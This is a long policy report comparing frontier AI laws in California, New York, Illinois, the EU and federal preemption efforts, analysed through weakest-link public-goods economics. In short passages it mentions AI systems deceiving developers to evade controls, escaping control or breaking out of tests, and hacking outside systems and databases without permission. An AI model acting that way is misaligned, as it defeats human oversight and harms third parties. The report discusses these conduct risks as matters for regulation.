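# Coordinating state, federal and international regulation of frontier AI

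## What makes a jurisdiction a weak link

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, large systems that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States, build them, and people use them all over the world. The law is much more scattered than the industry. California, New York and Illinois each have a statute on frontier models, the European Union has its AI Act, and China has its own rules, but the United States has no general federal law on the subject.

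A jurisdiction is a weak link when its lax or missing rules expose people elsewhere to a risk that other jurisdictions have tried to control. This can happen because a model can do harm far from where its developer works. Even if a government regulates its own developers strictly, its people are still exposed if a developer elsewhere faces no regulation. Anyone coordinating the rules has to ask whether they can fit together so that one weak rule does not undo the rest. Another question is which level of government should set a binding standard first, meaning a legal requirement backed by penalties or orders.

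### Which models, and whose law

US laws mostly define frontier models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, companies that train such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The EU's threshold for its strictest tier is ten times lower, at 10^25. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and about fifteen between the two thresholds. On those estimates, the EU threshold covered roughly six times as many models as California's.

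A government also needs a basis for jurisdiction, meaning a link to the company that makes its law apply. If a developer has its headquarters in San Francisco, trains its model in a rented data center in Texas, sells access in Paris and has users in Nairobi, all four places have some claim to regulate it, each on different grounds.

A government has the most power over companies headquartered in its territory, because their officers and bank accounts are there. In June 2026, CSIS reports, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. A foreign government probably could not have enforced such an order worldwide. A government can also claim jurisdiction based on where a model is trained. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) uses this ground along with others. Its final text, New York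 State Senate's *S. 8828*, covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part" in the state. Governments can regulate hardware too. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on the operators of computing clusters as well as on developers.

Under *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply with the act wherever the company is based. For AI systems, a separate category in the act, the article also covers providers abroad when someone uses the system's output in the EU, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*.

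SB 53 has no clause on territory. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's territorial clause could help its law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine US courts use to strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily.

Some of these grounds for jurisdiction are easier to escape than others. A company can move its office or its training runs, at some expense, but it can escape a law on sales only by giving up its customers there. However, a law on sales has no effect until the company makes a sale, and some of the worst risks arise earlier.

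### Duplication, conflict and gap

Critics usually call the current regulation of AI a patchwork, but they use the word for complaints that have little to do with each other. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate* describes supporters of the moratorium who feared conflicting state rules, while Democratic opponents feared that blocking the states without a federal framework would leave the field unrestrained.

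Duplication means that two governments ask for the same thing. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, and the RAISE Act requires it to report the incident to New York within 72 hours. Filing two reports is a nuisance, but a developer that files both within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

Conflicting laws are worse for the company because it cannot obey one without breaking the other. For example, a state might order a developer to publish a test result that the national government wants kept secret. SB 53 prevents that particular conflict by letting developers redact documents for national security or to comply with federal law. Real conflicts over frontier safety seem rare so far. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety framework (a document on how the developer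 identifies and limits severe risks), publish it, assess the risks and reduce them.

A gap is a risk that no rule covers, and a compute threshold can leave one. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A developer in a country with no rules is a larger gap.

Only a gap in regulation creates a weak link. A developer that faces two overlapping or even contradictory laws is still regulated, and the harm from the overlap is mostly the cost of compliance. But a conflict can become a gap if a court or legislature resolves it by removing one law without replacing it. Some gaps also matter little to outsiders, since a country with no AI law puts hardly anyone beyond its borders at risk if it has no frontier developer and no stored copies of a frontier model.

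### Preemption, floors and ceilings

In the United States, federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. California's SB 53 similarly overrides city and county rules adopted from 2025 onward on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Preemption mainly takes two forms. A federal floor sets a national minimum and lets states require more. If a state has chosen level s and the floor is f, the level in that state is the larger of the two, max(s, f). A federal ceiling bars states from requiring more than c, so the level is min(s, c). A ceiling does not change the level in a state below c unless Congress also writes a federal standard at c. A review of earlier technologies by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found that Congress does not typically preempt state law without putting a federal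 standard in its place.

### Weakest links, sums and best shots

How much damage one lax government does depends on how the separate governments' efforts combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways this can happen for public goods, which are benefits that are open to everyone and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. In the ordinary case, the protection everyone gets is the sum of the contributions. In the best-shot case, it equals the largest contribution, and the rest add nothing. In the weakest-link case, it equals the smallest contribution. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the original article, gives the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where X is the protection and xᵢ is what each party contributes.

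*The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* traces the phrase "weakest link" to dikes around an island, where the sea comes in at the lowest dike. The economist Hal Varian uses city walls instead in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In one case, the city's defense depends on the total work that all the builders put into a single wall. If attackers come over the wall at its lowest point, the defense depends only on the builder who does the least work. If there are several walls, one behind another, it depends only on the highest.

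Varian then works out what self-interested parties would do. Party i gains vᵢ if the defense holds, which happens with probability P, and each unit of effort costs it cᵢ. The party stops at the level x̄ᵢ where one more unit costs as much as the added safety is worth to it, so vᵢP′(x̄ᵢ) = cᵢ. In the weakest-link case, any effort beyond the other party's is wasted, so each party matches the other's effort up to its own stopping point. At any shared level from zero to the lower of the two stopping points, neither party gains by changing its effort alone. The party with the lower ratio of vᵢ to cᵢ therefore sets the upper limit, and both can get stuck below it.

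When the parties move in turn and can see earlier moves, they end at the top of the stable range. This gives governments a reason to go first, though going first cannot pull a reluctant party past its own stopping point. In Varian's model, a standard of due care can do that by making a party that falls short pay for the other's losses. Laboratory evidence supports at least part of the theory. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods, and their experiments supported the prediction.

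Strict governments have not lowered their standards to match the laxest jurisdiction's. If frontier AI were purely a weakest-link problem, they should have, because their extra strictness would add no safety. Either they expect others to follow their lead, or they think some of the risk does not depend on the laxest jurisdiction.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies all three models to different parts of the field. It treats common assessment standards as a matter of aggregate effort, technical breakthroughs as best shots, and basic monitoring as a weakest-link good, like disease surveillance, where an outbreak anywhere can cross borders. Individual risks can be sorted the same way.

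A jurisdiction can be a weak link in preventing theft of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A thief needs only one copy, so a model is only as secure as the least protected place that stores it. However, poor security at a company with less advanced models exposes only those models. The relevant laws are those of the jurisdictions where copies are stored.

One lax jurisdiction matters more for some kinds of customer misuse than for others. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon can try one service after another until one provides it, and a single success may be catastrophic. The harm from fraud and petty hacking adds up case by case, so strict rules for the services with the most customers would prevent much of it even if one lax service stayed open. Laws that apply based on where a service is sold or used can reach both kinds of misuse.

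A model could escape its developer's control during development, perhaps before anyone has bought access to it. A law that applies only at sale would then come too late. Laws on development can cover this risk, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require large frontier developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their own models internally. If one escape could do enormous damage, everyone's safety depends on the least careful frontier developer. Research on controlling models looks more like a best-shot good, since one laboratory's discovery can serve all the others, but each developer still has to adopt it.

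### An illustration with three states

In this hypothetical example, states A and B require a safety level of 8 out of 10, and state C requires 2. Every firm does exactly what the law requires.

Suppose first that each firm is regulated where it develops its models, and that firms can move. A firm in A works at safety level 8. If moving costs less than the extra safety work, the firm moves to C and works at level 2. Its customers in A and B then use a level-2 model, even though the laws there have not changed. If one of three equal firms in A moves, the average level is 6 and the highest is 8, but the effective level for a weakest-link risk is 2, the lowest of the three.

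Now suppose the law applies where a product is sold, and each firm builds one product for all markets. That product must reach 8 to be legal in A and B, so buyers in C also get 8 and C's rule has no effect. If separate versions were cheap to make, C's rule would matter because firms would sell a version at 2 there.

State levels of 8, 8 and 2 become 5, 5 and 2 under a federal ceiling of 5, and 8, 8 and 5 under a federal floor of 5. The table gives the lowest level at which any firm works, assuming under development law that at least one firm has moved to C.

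| Federal rule | Law follows development | Law follows sale, one product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 |
| Ceiling of 5, no federal standard | 2 | 5 |
| Ceiling of 5 that is also the federal standard | 5 | 5 |
| Floor of 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Any of the above, plus a foreign developer that publishes model weights under no rule | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row hold only for weakest-link risks, and only if the foreign model is capable enough to do the harm in question. If it trails the frontier by a year, the domestic rules have delayed the harm by a year. For harms that add up, an unregulated model has a much smaller effect. If it accounts for a tenth of all use and everything else scores 8, the average is still 7.2.

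The floor does at least as well as any alternative in both columns. The bare ceiling never does better than no federal rule, and under sale law it does worse. Consistent with this, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a federal law that fails to meet minimum conditions should preempt no state law on frontier AI, and that even a strong one should preempt narrowly.

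But the table measures only protection, not cost or consent. C's voters chose level 2 but are subject to A's level 8. R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* makes this objection about California, whose laws it says will govern many firms and activities far outside the state. A Lawfare article similarly argues that a badly designed state experiment with a general-purpose technology easily burdens people who live elsewhere. Restraining outlier states is also one of three purposes that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found behind past preemption, along with preventing a fragmented national industry and drawing on federal expertise. The result in the right-hand column is good for C if A's level 8 represents a sensible rule, but if it represents expensive paperwork, a ceiling that includes a real federal standard looks much better than the table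 suggests.

### Competition between governments

The illustration held the state levels fixed, but in practice A can cut its requirement when it sees firms leaving. A government gains jobs and tax revenue when a developer arrives, while much of the danger falls on people elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "regulatory flight" for developers moving to places with lighter rules. They also describe rival countries as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all put safety first, but each fears its competitors will spend the money on offensive capabilities or economic advantage instead. If this theory is right, standards should fall over time, fastest where a law covers only development within its borders and moving is cheap, and companies should relocate or credibly threaten to.

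There are also reasons to expect strict rules in large markets to last, companies to stay, and smaller jurisdictions to copy the rules. A company cannot avoid a law on sales by moving, so a large market can keep a strict rule and companies may apply it abroad, which the law professor Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. A powerful state may also pay for safety by itself. Blomquist and colleagues borrow the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, in which one member gains enough from a public good to supply it whatever others do. This works for research and for harms that accumulate, but it works badly when safety depends on the least careful jurisdiction, because one government's extra effort cannot raise the minimum.

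The American record fits neither theory very well. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing company practice became law. That looks a little like a race to the bottom, except that Illinois then required the third-party evaluations that California and New York had dropped from their bills. CSIS also doubts that the Brussels effect explains why European and American rules look alike. It attributes the similarity to the same few companies, researchers and advocacy groups taking part in the drafting on both sides of the Atlantic. If that is right, standards will tend to settle near what the leading developers already do. It is still unclear what would happen if a state imposed a very costly rule while a neighbor offered a cheap way to avoid it. The laws in California and New York mostly require publication and reporting, which probably costs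 a large developer far less than moving would.

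## The shared model law of California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois enacted their frontier AI laws between September 2025 and July 2026. The three statutes share their main definitions, most of their duties and long stretches of wording, although Congress had not told the states to legislate and they signed no agreement with one another. A developer that has prepared for one has done much of the work for the other two.

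### From SB 1047 to a common text

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was far stricter. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers test their models for safety, comply with audit requirements and build in a "kill switch", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Companies renting out computing clusters would also have had to check who their customers were, according to CSIS. In his veto message, quoted in Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Newsom objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large AI systems.

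Newsom then convened a working group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, brought forward SB 53 to carry out its recommendations. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 did not require a kill switch, put no duties on cluster operators, and allowed 15 days to report incidents instead of SB 1047's 72 hours. In July 2025, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators, but they removed it before the final text. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw the same shift from liability toward transparency across the state bills that followed SB 1047.

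New York's RAISE Act originally differed from California's SB 53. The legislature passed it in June 2025, before SB 53 became law, and Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a version for companies that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December. MultiState reports that lawmakers then replaced much of its text with California's. They also copied the preamble. In New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the legislature declares New York to be "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", as California had declared itself to be, and keeps wildfire forecasting in the list of expected benefits.

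Illinois enacted its law last, in July 2026, and drew on both California's and New York's. The whistleblower section of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows California's almost word for word. The act's registration rules follow New York's, down to the list of owners with a 5 percent stake. According to the Daily Herald, Governor JB Pritzker said at the signing that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling.

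CSIS attributes the similarity to overlap among drafters and gives several examples. Most state bills still use the compute threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio campaigned for SB 1047 and soon afterward chaired a group drafting the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the California working group's report and was vice chair of another EU drafting group. Legislators in different states also coordinated.

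This account explains why so many governments settled on safety frameworks and disclosure better than it explains why New York replaced its own finished act with another state's wording. Copying is attractive because the text already exists and a company that complies with it in California has less reason to fight it elsewhere. Newsom also offered the law as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

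### The three statutes side by side

The figures below come from the statutes, except for the general start dates in California and Illinois, which come from law firms' summaries. Secondary sources disagree on some of them. For example, CSIS gives Illinois's usual reporting deadline as 15 days, but the statute sets it at 72 hours. CSIS also gives SB 53's start date as January 2027, but National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) confirms that the law took effect in January 2026.

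| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million the year before, counting affiliates | Same | Same |
| Every frontier developer publishes | A transparency report with each new model | Same | Same |
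| Large developers also publish | A safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
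| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower section | Yes, for safety staff | No | Yes, for safety staff; a general act covers others |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
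| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

The three laws regulate safety mainly through the safety framework that each large developer must write. The framework has to describe how the developer handles ten matters, including the capabilities it would treat as dangerous, its precautions and the security of its model weights. The developer must then comply with its framework, and a breach can bring a penalty. However, none of the statutes sets a level of safety. Each company decides how strict its framework is, and can loosen it later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Although the laws are nearly uniform, the safety levels they enforce can therefore differ from company to company, which is a serious limit for weakest-link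 risks.

Company practice was uneven before the laws took effect. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

Incident reporting has a high bar. All three statutes define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. A critical safety incident is then one of four things:

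- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a model breaks out of a test and hacks another company without hurting anyone, the developer may not have to report it unless the deception clause applies. After such an incident, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review in September 2026 that would extend the definition of a reportable incident to cover such cases, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

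New York and Illinois copied this definition, so their laws have the same gap, and amending California's law would not close it in theirs. New York might be able to act without its legislature, because its new office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements.

The penalties are small for companies of this size, since a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the top tier. But each state treats its duties as additional to those under other laws, so the fines add up. A large developer that failed to report an incident to any of the three states could owe up to $3 million. A second such failure could add up to $7 million, with $1 million owed to California and $3 million each to New York and Illinois.

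The three states' laws differ most on whistleblower protection. California's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed this group. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no rule seems to have less protection. Illinois gives safety staff the same special protections, but its general Whistleblower Act also covers any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger to the public. New York removed the whistleblower section from its act before the act was final, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

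### Illinois's annual audit

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether a company follows its framework, so the state has to rely on press reports, tips from insiders and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois tried to fix this by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, if that is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds nothing comparable in the California and New York laws.

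Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The audit report describes any material departures from the requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

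This audit checks compliance and does not require any test of the model. A company with an undemanding framework could pass every year. The audit also covers only the act's section on frameworks and disclosure, so an auditor has no mandate to look for incidents the company failed to report.

Illinois's audit requirement could still work as a national rule. A developer normally has one framework for the whole company, so an audit done for Illinois covers the same framework the developer uses in other states. If the published report describes a departure from the framework, the attorneys general of California and New York can use it as a lead, since a developer that breaks its own framework violates their states' laws too. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents may spread in a similar way. Once a company has written up an incident for New York and Illinois, it gains little by waiting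 the additional 12 days that California allows.

A developer could avoid the audit by staying out of Illinois, but few companies would give up that many customers to save an auditor's fee. A costlier rule might make staying out worthwhile. It would also strengthen the complaint, which R Street has already made about California, that one state's voters are deciding for the rest of the country.

### When a federal rule can stand in for the state's

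All three statutes have an equivalence clause, under which a developer can satisfy some or all of the state law by complying with a federal rule. California's clause covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents. In the text that AGORA archives, it works like this:

1. A federal law, regulation or guidance document sets a standard for incident reporting that is substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. Its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to provide for any report to California.
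2. California's Office of Emergency Services may then adopt a regulation designating that document.
3. A developer that wants to use the federal route declares this to the office.
4. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as meeting California's. Missing it is a violation of California law.
5. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation. The office must revoke it if the federal document no longer qualifies.

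Guidance documents are usually not binding, but under the fourth step, the state can enforce a designated one against a developer that opts into it. California could therefore make a voluntary federal standard legally binding, though only on companies that choose it.

The clause could also leave California unaware of incidents. If a federal agency required reports within 72 hours and California designated that rule, developers that opted in would report only to the agency, and California would rely on the agency to pass the reports on. New York's clause is otherwise nearly identical, but it addresses this problem by requiring developers to send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time.

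Illinois offers developers broader relief but sets a stricter condition. A developer on the federal route is treated as complying with the entire act, including its framework and audit requirements, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. But the federal rule must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's.

A federal rule with a ten-day deadline would therefore satisfy California but almost certainly not New York or Illinois. A 72-hour rule could satisfy California and New York, but it could satisfy Illinois only if it also required audits. Even then, developers would have to meet California's and New York's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. Congress could use these clauses to reduce duplicate filing without preempting state law, but it would have to match the strictest state on each point. So far it has not passed a law that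 the states could designate. Random Lengths News noted in September 2026 that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

None of the clauses covers another state's or country's law, so reporting to Illinois does not count as reporting to New York. This hardly matters for published documents, because each state lets a developer include its transparency report in a larger document, such as the "system card" that companies already release with a new model, and one document can serve all three states. When California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions each year, it must follow any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

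### SB 53 after its first year

The fullest study of how SB 53 is being carried out is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and twelve others. It describes the law as a response to a dilemma in which governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, makes them disclose the evidence and gives the state some means of checking it, so that later laws can be based on better information.

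The study by Ziosi and colleagues finds that California has yet to settle which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive. It also finds that the state will need more capacity to evaluate models, a way to make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and an answer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. The risks have become less hypothetical. In the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission.

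The study is sympathetic to the law, and one of its writers now works at California's Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic. But its list of the law's weaknesses matches what outside critics had already said, which makes it more credible. There is little public data to check it against yet. The state's first summary of incident reports is due on January 1, 2027, and will contain only anonymized totals. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

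Supporters and critics differ mainly on whether this is a good place to begin. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants a stronger federal law, quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". The two views are compatible if legislatures use the information companies disclose to write better rules. If they never do, the laws will mostly just require companies to keep promises they wrote themselves.

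### Who falls outside

On CSIS's reading, the California threshold covered only two developers in mid-2026, xAI (for Grok 3 and Grok 4) and OpenAI (for GPT-4.5). That is probably too few, because the count relies on outside estimates of training compute and the statutes add all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. But it shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell who is covered. SB 53 addresses this problem by requiring the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

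The California legislature knew that its compute threshold could leave out dangerous models. It wrote in its findings that smaller companies might one day pose a catastrophic risk and that it might then need another law. An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to propose a remedy if such a risk emerged, but legislators dropped that provision. The yearly review of definitions produces only a recommendation, so the thresholds stay the same until the legislature votes to change them.

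The revenue threshold leaves a different gap. A startup with billions in investment and almost no revenue could train a model as powerful as any on the market without becoming a large frontier developer. It would have to publish a basic transparency report, tell the truth about catastrophic risk and report critical incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. In all three states, the main penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. If the startup hid an incident, it would break the law, but the attorney general could not collect the $1 million penalty.

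Companies that only use, host or build on someone else's model are not covered either, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. This probably includes a company that removes the safeguards of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, with a little extra training, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that the company itself used.

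Bills in other states would close some of these gaps and repeat others. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would set its thresholds by spending instead of computing operations, covering developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a model and more than $100 million in total over a year. CSIS thinks the bill's drafters had in mind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost about $6 million. The bill would also require outside audits but let developers decide whether to report incidents. Massachusetts's Senate Bill 2630 would set thresholds close to California's and leave outside evaluation optional. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Connecticut has already enacted narrower requirements on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

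A developer is not exempt merely because it is based in a state without such a law. If a Texas company trains its model in Texas and sells access to it across the country, its sales in New York bring it under the RAISE Act, and the Illinois registration duty has a similar reach. SB 53 has no clause on territory, so a court would have to decide how strong a link to California the law requires, but a company with many customers there would have trouble arguing that it has no link.

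Leaving California is also slow. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that developers could not move all their researchers out of the state within months, and that only the next few months matter if AI is about to speed up its own development. Wiblin is campaigning for stricter California rules. The argument weakens if the technology takes longer, because a company with five years to plan can open its next laboratory elsewhere.

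Moving would help the Texas company most if it sold nothing and kept the model for its own research. The RAISE Act would then not apply, as long as no part of the development or operation took place in New York. Illinois would have no obvious basis for applying its law, and California's basis would be doubtful. These laws would therefore largely not cover the model's escape or theft, which are both weakest-link risks.

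## The attempt to block state AI laws in Congress and the courts

While California, New York and Illinois were writing these laws, the Trump administration and Republican leaders in Congress were trying to stop states from regulating AI, with no federal standard to replace state rules. In the three-state illustration, this corresponds to a very low ceiling on state rules with no federal requirements beneath it.

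### Two failures in Congress

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, attached to the large budget bill of 2025. Under an early Senate version, states that broke the moratorium would have lost federal broadband money (Reason, 2025). Its sponsors kept revising the text to win votes. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a five-year compromise and then withdrew her support. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes her as saying that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own laws on children's online safety and privacy. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

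The dispute did not follow party lines. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had publicly backed the moratorium, while 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. S&P Global (2025) listed President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the US Chamber of Commerce among those who wanted a moratorium, through either the defense bill or an executive order. Some of the most conservative members of the House, including Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, opposed a moratorium as federal overreach. This attempt failed too. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, noted in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that Congress had passed no preemption proposal by December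 2025.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. In it, he criticizes a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and assigns tasks to several federal agencies to carry out until Congress passes a national standard. The table shows what the agencies had done by late 2026.

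| Step | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Began work January 9; now part of a larger task force |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Still overdue on April 24 |
| Notice denying some broadband funds to states on the list | March 11, 2026 | Still overdue on September 30 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | Draft in July |
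| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Depends on the list |
| Recommendation to Congress for a law | None | Four pages, March 20, 2026 |

Most of the other measures depended on the Commerce list. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that under the order, Commerce would first identify laws and the Justice Department would then challenge them. Without the list, the broadband notice had no states to name, and the FCC's 90-day period could not start. On April 24, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce and the FTC were more than a month late, and suggested that one reason was how little time the agencies had to develop novel policies that would survive in court.

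The FCC proceeding is the part of the order most relevant to frontier safety laws, since it could lead to a federal reporting standard that displaces conflicting state ones. According to Bullock, a leaked draft of the order criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed the law's concern with catastrophic risk as speculation. The final version names only Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and Bullock downgraded the likelihood of federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable."

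The attorney general set up the new group one day before the deadline, in the Department of Justice memo *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The department joined a suit against Colorado in April. It also filed a statement supporting Elon Musk's company xAI in a suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make sexual images of real people, as The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right* reported. Neither case concerns a frontier safety law. In October 2026, the attorney general folded the group into a Super Intelligence Task Force that focuses mainly on criminal and foreign misuse of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force can still bring civil suits, so states could still be sued, but it has many other duties.

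Bullock expected the threat to funding to have more effect than the lawsuits. The threat covers "non-deployment" money, which is for purposes other than building networks, from a $42.45 billion broadband program. About $21 billion remains after the states' construction plans (Keith 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). The amount at stake varies a lot between states. New Hampshire, for example, received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left over. Bullock cites two conservative writers who argued during the moratorium fight that small rural states need these funds, while California and New York can afford to give them up. If they are right, the threat has less effect on the states that already have frontier laws than on states that might have copied them.

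There is some evidence that Trump's order discouraged state legislatures. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by the middle of 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier, and suggested federal pressure might be part of the reason. But the count could have fallen by four simply because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, which all enacted AI laws in 2025, do not hold regular sessions in even years. The White House also lobbied Republican legislators directly over bills it disliked, so it is hard to attribute the decline to the order alone. The order did not stop Illinois from enacting its frontier law seven months after Trump signed the order.

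### The March 2026 framework

The legislative recommendation came out on March 20, 2026. According to Proskauer (2026), it covered child safety, privacy, copyright, liability and the preemption of state laws, and the administration wanted Congress to turn it into law by the end of the year. Axios called it more a list of priorities than a plan. At about the same time, Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released a 291-page draft of a national law.

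The order had directed the drafters to exempt some state laws from the recommendation, including those on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own use of AI. It did not list frontier safety among the exceptions. The exceptions apply only to the recommendation, so they do not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law.

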